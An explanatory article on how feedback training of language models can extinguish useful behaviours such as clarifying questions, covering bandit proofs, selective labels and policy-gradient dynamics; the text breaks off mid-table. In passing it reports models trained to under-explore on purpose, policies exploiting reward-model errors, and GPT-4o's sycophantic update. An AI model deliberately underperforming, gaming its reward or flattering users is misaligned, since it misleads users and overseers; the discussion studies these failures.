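# Feedback-trained policies that stop producing the behaviour needed to correct them

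## How feedback training can hide its own mistakes

Chatbots and many other AI systems learn part of their behaviour from feedback. The system produces an answer, a person or a computer program scores it, and training then makes similar answers more or less likely. But people and programs can only score what the system does. If training wrongly suppresses a good behaviour until the system almost never shows it, nobody gives the scores that could bring it back, and the mistake stays. A behaviour is *extinguished* when its probability has fallen so low that no person or program scoring the system can expect to see it, though the system may still be able to produce it.

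The problem predates chatbots and can affect anyone who learns only from the options they pick, including lenders, employers and people choosing a restaurant.

### The training loop

A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, treats a language model's prompt as the situation and, usually, the whole answer as the action. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and *sampling* means drawing one answer according to those probabilities. If you ask the same question twenty times, an answer with probability 0.05 will turn up about once. An answer with probability one in a billion will, in practice, never turn up.

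In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then sample pairs of answers from this model and ask people which answer in each pair is better. People can't judge every answer in a long training run, so the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method others followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

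A policy under this pressure will find the reward model's errors and exploit them, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives for adding a *KL penalty*. The policy then maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that people actually rated, since those came from the starting model, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

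Mathematics and programming allow a simpler method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and typically gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from where it began.

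*On-policy* data are examples that the current policy produced. *Off-policy* data come from anything else, including people, other models, and clearly different earlier versions of the policy. Usage varies, and some researchers count the starting model's answers as on-policy. During reinforcement learning, the scores that drive the updates are mostly for on-policy data, so the policy's own behaviour largely determines which behaviours get feedback.

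### Two errors of the same size

A chatbot that receives an ambiguous request can answer at once, guessing what the user meant, or ask a clarifying question first. In this example, answering at once satisfies 60% of users and asking first satisfies 70%, so the two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.7. The learner isn't given these values. It keeps a running average for each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate, which makes it a *greedy learner*. It has answered at once many times, and its estimate for that action is correct at 0.6. It has asked first only ten times, and by bad luck only four of those conversations went well, when seven would have been typical, so its estimate for asking is 0.4. About one learner in twenty would have four or fewer successes in ten tries.

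The learner's average is 0.6 for answering and 0.4 for asking, so it answers the next request at once. The result updates the average for answering, but only asking could correct the 0.4, so the learner keeps answering. After a thousand requests, the error means that about a hundred fewer users are satisfied than would have been without it, yet the learner's records show no sign of a problem.

If the learner instead overestimates asking, believing it is worth 0.9 when it is still worth 0.7, it keeps asking and so collects the evidence that corrects the error. Seven conversations in ten go well, and the average falls towards 0.7. The error also shrinks when asking is the wrong choice. If asking is worth only 0.5 and ten lucky trials put the estimate at 0.9, roughly thirty more tries bring the average down to 0.6, and the learner goes back to answering. By then it has lost about three satisfied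 users.

An underestimate does harm only when it falls below the estimate for the rival action. If the learner had estimated the value of asking at 0.65, asking would still have looked best, and in most cases the average would have risen to its true value.

Psychologists and management scholars call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, illustrates it with restaurants. People return to the ones they like and avoid the ones where they ate badly, so they seldom retest an unfairly low opinion. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias can arise even when the learner doesn't stay away entirely. In the simplest case, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across many learners,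 the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of estimates are below zero. The estimates skew negative because ten new draws shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3.

Denrell's bias fades as the samples pile up. A learner that has stopped sampling gets no such relief.

A policy in RLHF can behave much like this greedy learner, even though the KL penalty keeps it from completely abandoning what the starting model did. Under the policy that best balances score against penalty, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model asked a clarifying question 5% of the time and the reward model scores asking 0.2 below answering, the same gap as above. If training runs to its optimum with β at 0.05, the policy asks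 about once in a thousand requests. With β at 0.01, it asks about once in nine billion. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. So the penalty may keep the probability of a behaviour above zero and still leave raters with no examples of it to judge.

In RLHF, the reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains, so trying an action during training only returns the reward model's score for it, right or wrong. Errors in those scores can't be corrected until people see the new policy's answers. This can happen quickly when the reward model overrates a behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged on their impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests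 that a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably helped to cause this. Tests before launch had missed the behaviour, and users in a small trial had liked it, but after the release everyone could see it. The rollout finished on a Friday, by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback. If the update had instead removed a useful habit that few users knew to expect, their clicks would have contained no examples of it.

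### What makes an error permanent

Ordinary feedback cannot correct a learner that undervalues a good action if the learner has stopped taking that action and gets no information about it from any other source.

Removing any one of these conditions fixes the problem, at least in principle. If the learner overvalues an action, it takes that action and the error shows up, as described above. If a rule forces the learner to ask every so often, its estimate of the value of asking keeps being updated. Off-policy data, such as answers from a different model or transcripts of human support staff who ask questions, can supply the behaviour the learner no longer produces. Developers already use some data of this kind for other reasons. According to Lambert, the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, mixed the model's own answers with answers from a pool of other models.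 However, such a pool may not contain the particular behaviour that went missing.

Theorists study a simplified version of this problem called *apple tasting*. The learner can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it, so it learns nothing from the apples it rejects. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) give hiring as a practical example, since a firm reads every application but learns much more about the candidates it interviews.

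### Three histories behind one missing behaviour

Imagine a chatbot that never asks clarifying questions. An outside observer sees one fact, and at least three different histories could have produced it.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that commercial models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters often see such questions and dislike them. Raters usually compare single replies, and a question looks unfinished next to a complete answer, even if the answer rests on a guess about what the user wanted. The question's value only shows after the user has replied. Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't have the commercial models' rating data to check this conjecture. If they are right, the feedback exists but is misleading, and the solution is to change what raters see before they judge.

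Raters may also never have seen the behaviour, in which case even flawless scoring can make no difference. One example is *abstaining*, which means declining to answer when unsure. Many training methods sample several responses to a prompt and compare each one's reward with the group's average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if every sampled response is an answer, changing the penalty setting meant to encourage abstaining subtracts the same constant from every reward. The average drops by that constant too, so the comparisons stay the same however large the change.

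RLVR can also fail to reinforce correct behaviour that the model rarely produces. Lambert notes that a problem the model solves 0% of the time yields no learning signal, since all of its attempts fail equally, and many developers screen such problems out before training. If the model uses a correct method once in a thousand attempts, a batch of sixteen has a 1.6% chance of including it, so training would rarely reward the method even though the checker would accept it every time.

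The third possibility is that training has damaged the model's ability to ask a useful question. More feedback on sampled answers won't help then until someone teaches the skill again. This diagnosis is often wrong, though it is easy to assume. Che and colleagues trained models that went silent on questions they could demonstrably still solve, even with a KL penalty in place. If an unusual prompt or thousands of samples produce even one good clarifying question, that proves the ability survives. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, since the prompt may have been the wrong one.

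The same model can also go through these histories one after another. In the worked example, the estimate of 0.4 came from ten real conversations, so the learner had evidence against asking when it stopped asking. If those conversations were unrepresentative, or if users' tastes change a year later, its new data will not show it.

### The missing records

Statisticians say the resulting dataset has *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. For example, D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a graduate student for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But when the officer had refused a loan that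 the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which used bail decisions as its main example.

This can happen without any person or model intending it, even when the loan officers are careful and the raters honest. Denrell's learners take averages, but the effect is nearly as strong in learners who reason perfectly. Learners who update by Bayes' rule, the textbook standard for weighing evidence, are unbiased as a group, yet under standard assumptions most of them still end up with too low an estimate whenever good first impressions lead to larger samples. *Exploration Hacking* reports that researchers have also trained language models to under-explore on purpose.

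Evidence of a mistake is hard to find when a policy has stopped producing the behaviour that would reveal it. Consider two chatbots that never ask clarifying questions. Both answer every request at once and satisfy 60% of their users. Asking would be worth 0.4 for the first, which is right not to ask, and 0.7 for the second, which is wrong not to. Their logs look the same no matter how many conversations they contain, because only conversations in which the chatbot asked could tell the two apart, and neither has produced any. D'Amour describes the general difficulty that the data available for judging a decision system were collected under the system people want to improve.

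## Proofs about learners that always choose what looks best

The chatbot in the worked example stopped asking clarifying questions after ten unlucky conversations. We can't tell from one invented case how often a greedy learner discards its best option, or whether a longer trial period would prevent this. Mathematicians have answered much of this for the *multi-armed bandit*, a simple model of learning by trial named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

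In this model, the learner has a fixed set of options, called arms. In each round it picks one and receives a random reward, but it doesn't see what the other arms would have given. Each arm has a fixed average reward, unknown to the learner. Theorists measure performance by *regret*, the expected reward lost compared with picking the best arm every time. With a good method, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret instead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is called *linear regret*, the learner keeps losing reward at the same average rate.

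### Two arms, one trial each

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. A greedy learner starts with one trial of each arm. The probability that A gives 0 and B gives 1 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, B's average will drift down towards 0.5 but never reach 0, because the first success stays in the record. A's average stays at 0, so the learner plays B for ever.

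The learner can also fail permanently when both arms first return 0. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it stays forever with whichever arm gives a reward first, which is B in about 45% of these cases. This raises the chance of permanent failure to at least 29%. A learner stuck on B loses an average of 0.1 per round, so the greedy learner's regret averages at least 0.029 per round however long it runs. A wider gap between the arms makes permanent failure rarer but doesn't rule it out. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, where the greedy learner still fails to settle on the better arm at least 1% of the time.

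### Prices and hot stoves

Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) treats a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product as a bandit player. Each price is an arm, and the seller learns how well a price works only by charging it. Unlike a greedy learner, this seller plans ahead, valuing future profit less than present profit, and experiments whenever the expected future profit justifies the immediate cost. Even so, the seller can settle on the wrong price and never discover the mistake, because at some point another experiment costs more than it is expected to bring in.

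The term "hot stove effect" comes from *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) and alludes to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March proposed that this happens because the results of risky options vary more, so learners more often drop them after a bad start. Observers tend to attribute the same behaviour to temperament or culture.

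### Starting with more data

One trial per arm is very little data to base a decision on, so the obvious reply is to collect more first. If the learner tries each arm ten times, the chance that A fails every time is only about one in ten thousand.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that this calculation underestimates how often a greedy learner abandons the better option. In the paper's model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. If every customer takes the product with the higher average, the crowd behaves exactly like a greedy learner. Customers stop choosing the better product if its average starts somewhat below its rival's and the rival's average then stays above that level, even if some of the better product's early trials succeeded.

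Suppose each product starts with N reviews. If the true gap between the products is small compared with 1/√N, the probability that no later customer picks the better one is at least a constant times 1/√N. Collecting a hundred times as many reviews therefore lowers this minimum only tenfold. For a gap of 0.1, this relationship holds up to roughly a hundred reviews per product, after which the minimum falls exponentially. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't give a percentage for a given pair of products.

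Banihashem and colleagues also let a customer's opinion of a product with n reviews differ from its average by up to √(η/n), where η sets how far opinions can stray. Mild optimism helps because it favours products with few reviews, but for any fixed η the failure probability stays above a minimum that shrinks exponentially with η. Pessimism of any strength leaves roughly the same minimum as no bias. To remove the failure, optimism has to grow with the number of customers. A small share of optimistic customers is enough, because they produce enough reviews of the neglected product to protect the rest. Making optimists ten times rarer mainly increases the losses during the early learning period tenfold.

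These customers choose only once, so they have no selfish reason to experiment. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, gave each person several decisions in a row. One of their examples is a user who tries a few prompts on an AI system and shares the results. This user may well test a doubtful option early, because a success would improve their later choices.

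Learning still fails with positive probability. The proof covers two options and users who reason by Bayes' rule. It holds whether users care about their total, best or worst result, provided that each try takes a little effort. Suppose each user has five tries. Once the better option's record is so poor that even four successes in a row wouldn't lift it above the other option, no user gains by trying it, so the next user sees the same record. The proven minimum probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of tries per user grows, but nobody yet knows how fast the true probability falls. If tries take no effort and users can't skip them, the conclusion can reverse. A user who wants only one good result and gets it on the first try has no preference between the options for the remaining tries. If such users then choose at random, they test both options.

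### Decoys

In the models so far, playing one arm gives no information about the other. When options are related, as they often are in practice, a learner can discover its mistake without repeating the neglected action. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens.

Their learner starts with a list of possible worlds. Each world gives every arm an average reward, and one world on the list is the true one. In every round the learner finds the world that best fits its data and plays the arm that is best in that world. A *decoy* is a false world whose best arm is really inferior, but which is right about what that arm pays. In symbols,

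f_decoy(b) = f_true(b) < f_true(a),

where f gives each arm's average reward, b is the best arm in the decoy and a is the best arm in reality.

For the two arms above, the world in which A's average reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.5 is a decoy. A learner that adopts it plays B and averages 0.5 per round, as the decoy predicts. The decoy is wrong only about A, which the learner never plays. But if the learner knows from the start that the two averages add up to 1.1, it can rule out the decoy, because B can average 0.5 only if A averages 0.6. Every round spent on B is then also evidence about A, and the greedy learner recovers.

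Slivkins and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of worlds, this condition determines whether the greedy learner succeeds. If the true world has no decoy, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each arm, it has a positive probability of playing the decoy's arm forever. For this to happen, the first trials of the other arms must give results close to the decoy's values and, independently, the running average of the decoy's arm must stay close to its true value from then on. The decoy then fits the data best in every round.

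Greedy succeeds on problems without decoys, but so does any method that stops playing an arm once the data show that it is inferior.

Slivkins and colleagues also found that decoys exist for almost all problems in several standard families, including one in which reward is a weighted sum of an option's features and one in which similar options must have similar rewards. They extended the theorem to learners that observe more than the reward, which covers reinforcement learning over several steps. In this extended version, a decoy must match everything the learner observes while following the policy that is optimal for the decoy.

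The theorem guarantees only that the probability of failure is above zero, and the proven minimum can be extremely small. It also assumes that in every round the learner finds the possible world that best fits its data. Training a neural network by small gradient steps doesn't do this, so policies trained this way need separate proofs.

### When exploration comes free

Greedy learners can do well when the situations they face vary enough to make them try different actions. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees some information before each choice, as a chatbot sees the user's request. Some requests are so ambiguous that even a learner that underestimates the value of clarifying questions will ask one. If a single formula determines the value of asking across all requests, the results of those conversations can correct the learner's estimate for every request.

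Slivkins and colleagues proved a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If each action's features vary enough from round to round, following any policy reveals all the weights, and no decoy can exist. Even very small variation is enough in principle. The protection disappears if the neglected action's value depends on a weight that affects no other action, because no other action can reveal that weight. It also disappears for almost all problems in which the learner knows only that similar actions in similar contexts give similar rewards. Varied contexts help only if the learner can apply what it learns in one context to quite different ones.

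Having thousands of arms can also help a greedy learner. It will discard many good arms after a bad first trial, but if many are nearly as good as the best, some will survive. Jedor and colleagues proved that greedy's loss per round then shrinks towards zero, provided that the learner first picks a random subset of arms whose size suits the number of rounds. Greedy can even beat more careful methods over short periods, because they are still testing arms after greedy has settled on a good one. This protects the learner's total reward, though the learner doesn't return to the arms it has discarded. That may be harmless for a chatbot with many good ways to answer, but not if the lost behaviour was the only good one of its kind.

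Jedor and colleagues also cite a large empirical comparison of contextual methods in which the greedy method came a close second. The proofs of failure are compatible with that result, because a small chance of permanent error may barely affect an average over many problems.

### Three ways to keep testing

*Epsilon-greedy* learners usually take the arm with the best average, but with a small probability, ε, they pick an arm at random. With two arms and ε at 5%, a learner stuck on B tries A in 2.5% of rounds, or about 25 times in 1,000. An average over 25 trials is typically off by about 0.1, which is as large as the gap between the arms, so 1,000 rounds will often be enough for the learner to switch to A, but may not be. No error is permanent, because the learner never stops trying both arms.

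The random choices also continue after the learner has found the best arm. It keeps playing B in 2.5% of rounds, which loses 2.5 successes per thousand rounds. Regret therefore still grows linearly, although a learner stuck on B loses forty times as much. Lowering ε over time can reduce the loss, but Jedor and colleagues note that choosing ε well requires facts about the problem that the learner may not have. Random choice also tests each arm slowly when there are many. With 1,000 arms and a 5% rate, each arm gets about one random trial in 20,000 rounds.

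*Upper confidence bound* methods aim their tests at arms with few trials. The learner scores each arm by its average plus a bonus of √(η/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the arm, and plays the arm with the highest score. This is the same optimism as the customers', except that η now grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, take η = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. After the unlucky start, A scores 0 + 2.6 and B scores 1 + 2.6, so the learner plays B. B's bonus shrinks with each trial, and after at most two more rounds A has the higher score.

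For a fixed gap Δ between two arms, the regret of the standard version, UCB1, over T rounds is at most a constant times log(T)/Δ. Banihashem and colleagues describe this as essentially the best that any method can achieve. To achieve it, the learner tests the inferior arm heavily at first. If both averages equal their true values, a learner with the bonus above plays B about 190 times in 1,000 rounds. With η reset for 10,000 rounds, it plays B about 535 times, which is less than three times as many tests over ten times as many rounds.

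*Thompson sampling* uses chance more selectively than epsilon-greedy. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given the data so far. If the learner starts by treating all averages between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after one failure on A and one success on B it picks A with probability 1/6. The probability of picking an arm falls as evidence against it builds up, but never reaches zero. Thompson sampling has the same regret guarantee as UCB1, but the learner needs a starting distribution and has to update it after every reward.

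All three methods sometimes give a user an option that looks worse. Slivkins and colleagues point out that this user bears the risk while later users get most of the benefit, which may be unfair. Exploration also makes systems harder to build, and a platform can't force its customers to try an unpopular product. Employers and lenders who explore on purpose face similar objections.

### The same error in people

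In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), the psychologists Fazio, Eiser and Shook used a computer game called BeanFest to test whether people make this error. Players saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles and decided whether to eat each one. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Players who refused a bean learned nothing about it. The researchers chose which beans were good so that no simple rule, such as "more speckles are better", would separate them from the bad ones.

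In the first experiment, 88 students played a game in which they saw 36 beans three times each and earned five cents for every unit of energy they had left. They learned to stop eating bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. When they then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback, they classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones.

Bad experiences might be more memorable than good ones, so the second experiment tested whether that or missing feedback explained the result. Some of its 208 students saw a bean's value only if they accepted the bean, while the others also saw the value of each bean they refused. If people pay more attention to losses, both groups should have learned the bad beans better than the good ones. Only the group with partial feedback did, and by a large margin. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups,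 so full feedback mainly changed which mistakes people made.

In a later experiment, the researchers gave 75 students a note, supposedly from an earlier player, that correctly or incorrectly described one type of bean as good or bad. Students told that a bad type was good ate it at first, but by the fourth encounter they avoided it as often as students with accurate advice. Students told that a good type was bad mostly kept avoiding it through all 15 encounters. A minority tried it anyway, and students who ate it more often judged it far more accurately afterwards.

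In *Attitude learning through exploration*, Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007) repeated the game with 90 students and found the asymmetry again, except among those who received advice to eat when in doubt and followed it closely. This exception is weaker evidence than the feedback experiment, because the researchers assigned the advice at random but the students chose how closely to follow it.

Even with full feedback, players tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, which suggests a human bias towards caution separate from the effect of missing feedback. Fazio and colleagues also describe a simulation that trained a small neural network on the same beans. When the network learned from every bean, it made no errors. When it learned only from beans that it rated above a threshold, the equivalent of eating them, it still identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. The network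 had no built-in tendency to give losses extra weight, so the missing feedback was enough to produce the gap.

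## Proofs about policy-gradient training

The greedy learner in the bandit proofs keeps an estimate for each option and picks the option with the highest one. Language models instead learn by *policy gradient*, in which training shifts the model's parameters slightly after each scored sample to make well-rewarded answers more probable. Such a policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the proofs about greedy learners don't carry over directly. It can still stop producing a good answer forever under some update rules, and for longer than any training run lasts under others.

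### How hard training pushes on a rare action

Take the chatbot that either answers at once or asks a clarifying question. The network computes a number v, called a *logit*, and asks with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

This is the two-action case of *softmax*, the function that turns a list of logits into probabilities. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of −6.9 gives 0.001.

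After each sampled action, the plain method changes v in proportion to the reward. If the chatbot asked, v rises by (1 − p) × r_ask. If it answered, v falls by p × r_answer. Training multiplies both changes by a small constant, the learning rate. Since the chatbot asks with probability p and answers with probability 1 − p, the expected push on v is

p × (1 − p) × r_ask − (1 − p) × p × r_answer = p(1 − p)(r_ask − r_answer).

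The difference in reward sets the direction of the push, and p(1 − p) scales its size. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the same difference in reward produces a push about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001. Suppose training applied this average push exactly at every step, with a learning rate of 1 and a reward 0.1 higher for asking. The probability of asking would then take about 130 steps to rise from 10% to 50%, about 10,000 steps from 0.1%, and about 10 million from one in a million.

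Real training uses samples rather than the average, and at p = 0.001 a batch of eight contains a clarifying question less than 1% of the time. The other batches provide no score for asking. If answers earn positive rewards, each of those batches lowers v slightly, and only the rare batch with a question can raise it.

### Updates that commit too early

Trainers usually subtract a number called a *baseline* from every reward before updating. The expected update stays the same, because the baseline appears in both terms above and cancels. Individual updates change, however, and Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that these changes can determine whether a learner ever finds the best action.

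In Chung and colleagues' simplest example, the good action has a reward of 1, the bad action has a reward of 0, and the baseline is −1. When the learner takes the bad action, the reward minus the baseline is 0 − (−1) = 1, which is positive, so the update makes the bad action more probable. They call such updates *committal* because the learner becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, good or bad. A high baseline has the opposite effect, since most rewards then fall below it and the updates make the actions the learner didn't take more probable.

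Chung and colleagues ran this example with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that removes the shrinking factor from the expected push. With exact gradients, it learns exponentially faster than the plain method. With sampled actions, it ended up on the bad action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs at three increasing step sizes. They also proved that for any fixed baseline below zero and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability that the learner takes the bad action in every round forever.

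They found a similar failure with a more realistic baseline than −1. Trainers often choose baselines to reduce the noise in the updates. With three actions that have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises the noise can fall below 0.7, and each sample of the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the probability of the best action at every step, whichever action the learner samples.

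It may seem odd that a learner can lose an action for ever when the action's probability never reaches zero. What matters is how fast the probability falls. Suppose the good action starts at 1/2 and its probability halves each time the learner samples the bad one. The chance of never sampling the good action is then

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

If the probability instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of missing the good action for n rounds is

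1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n + 1),

which shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general test in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. An action's *committal rate* measures how quickly the total probability of all other actions shrinks when the learner samples that action in every round. If this probability shrinks like 1/t^α after t rounds, the committal rate is α. They proved that a learner whose committal rate exceeds 1 for any inferior action is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

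The plain softmax method has a committal rate of exactly 1. As an action's probability p grows, the factor (1 − p) in its update shrinks, which slows further growth. Natural policy gradient raises the sampled action's logit by at least a fixed amount every time, so the probabilities of the other actions shrink exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, natural policy gradient can settle permanently on any action, including the worst. Mei and colleagues also proved that a method without outside information about which action is best can't both be certain of reaching that action and converge faster than 1/t. Their proofs assume rewards without noise.

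These results matter for language models because natural policy gradient is the prototype for PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used in the last stage of InstructGPT's training. However, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if the trainer subtracts a baseline, the policy's current average reward, from each reward and controls the learning rate suitably. The paper attributes this to less aggressive updates, since the noise is unbounded with or without the baseline.

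Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient also converges under forced exploration, with any bounded baseline, if a separate rule keeps sampling every action often enough and the trainer uses *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each result by one divided by its chance of being sampled. The forced rate may decline over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. Forcing every action is practical when there are two, but a language model has too many possible answers for a rule to guarantee each one a useful minimum rate, so the rule would have to apply to broad kinds of behaviour, such as asking or answering.

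### "Never" and "in practice never"

The plain softmax method does better in theory. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that it converges to the best action with probability 1, even with noisy rewards and no deliberate exploration. Action probabilities can't fall faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the learner samples every action infinitely often. The proof needed a small learning rate, but *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

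Policy-gradient training can lose a behaviour in two ways. A natural-gradient learner with a bad baseline may never take the good action again, even in an infinitely long run. A plain softmax learner will eventually return to it, but this can take arbitrarily long. In the example from the first section, a KL penalty strength of 0.01 left the probability of a clarifying question at about one in nine billion. A training run that samples ten million answers has roughly one chance in 900 of containing even one such question. The proof of convergence still applies to that policy, but in practice the policy will never ask a clarifying question.

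The problem persists even with exact gradients. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks in which rewards depend on a series of decisions and training is very slow even from a reasonable starting policy. The number of training steps is the number of possible situations raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. Chung and colleagues proved that the plain method converges, but in their experiments it could likewise stay stuck near the bad action.

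### Groups of answers that teach nothing

Many developers of reasoning models train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of G answers and a checker scores them. Each answer's *advantage*, the weight that its score gets in the update, is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient from rewards. Rewards therefore provide no learning signal on problems that the model never solves.

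If a model uses the only method that solves a problem with probability w, the chance that a group of G sampled answers doesn't include it is (1 − w)^G. For w = 0.01 and G = 8, this is 92.3%. For w = 0.001 it is 99.2%, and even groups of 256 lack the method 77.4% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that when w is small, the chance that a group's rewards differ at all is roughly G × w. A group that lacks a good behaviour can still produce a gradient if its answers earn different rewards, but that gradient only compares those answers with each other.

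Groups with equal rewards are common, partly because prompts vary in difficulty. If a model solved every problem half the time, only 12.5% of groups of four would have equal rewards. If it solved half the problems 10% of the time and the rest 90% of the time, its average success rate would be the same, but 66% of groups would have equal rewards. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 groups of four from one training run had equal rewards.

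GRPO gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) writes the weight of each correct answer as √(wrong answers / correct answers). A single correct answer in a group of eight gets √7, or about 2.6, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. The extra weight helps if the answer came from a good method, but a lucky guess gets the same weight.

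The extra weight doesn't make up for how rarely the behaviour appears. When its probability p is well below 1/G, a group almost always contains at most one example, and the expected push is about p√(G − 1). With groups of eight this is about 2.6p, which is larger than the plain method's push for a reward difference of 1 but still falls in proportion to p.

Some developers discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward and sample new ones until the batch is full. At p = 0.001 and G = 8, if all other answers earn the same reward, they need about 125 groups on average to find a usable one. Che and colleagues proved that this filter doesn't change the reward's expected contribution to the gradient per sampled answer. The contribution to each update is larger, but each update needs proportionally more samples.

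### Why the usual penalty fades too

The KL penalty should raise the probability of a suppressed behaviour back towards its starting value, but Che and colleagues proved that this effect weakens along with the effect of the reward. Their proof is for a model that chooses between answering and abstaining, and the same calculation applies to a choice between answering and asking.

Let p₀ be the starting model's probability of asking and v₀ its logit. For two actions, the usual penalty is β times

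KL(policy ‖ start) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

If p changes slightly, this quantity changes at the rate v − v₀. Training can't change p directly, though. It changes v, and p responds at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates and combining the result with the reward gives the total push on v:

p(1 − p) × [(r_ask − r_answer) − β(v − v₀)].

The penalty makes the bracket zero at v = v₀ + (r_ask − r_answer)/β, which is the optimum from the first section written in logits. But the factor p(1 − p) multiplies the bracket, so a policy that rarely asks moves towards that optimum very slowly.

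Suppose an error in the reward model has lowered the probability of asking from 5% to 0.1%, and developers then correct the error so that asking scores 0.1 above answering. The reward alone now gives a push toward asking of 0.0001, and the penalty, with β at 0.05, raises it to 0.0003. If asking and answering were equally likely, the reward alone would give a push of 0.025.

Developers often keep a policy varied by adding an *entropy bonus*, which rewards it for spreading its probability widely. The bonus's push on v is −v × p(1 − p), so it fades by the same factor. Both pulls fade slightly more slowly than the reward's push because v − v₀ and v grow in size as p falls. But they grow only like the logarithm of 1/p, which is far too slow to make up for the shrinking factor p(1 − p).

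Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence changes the result. The slope of KL(start ‖ policy) with respect to v is p − p₀, so the upward pull approaches β × p₀ as p approaches zero. The table compares the forces for a behaviour that the starting model showed 5% of the time, leaving out β and the weight of the entropy bonus.

| Source of the push | Size of the push on v | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | p = one in a million |
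|---|---|---|---|---|
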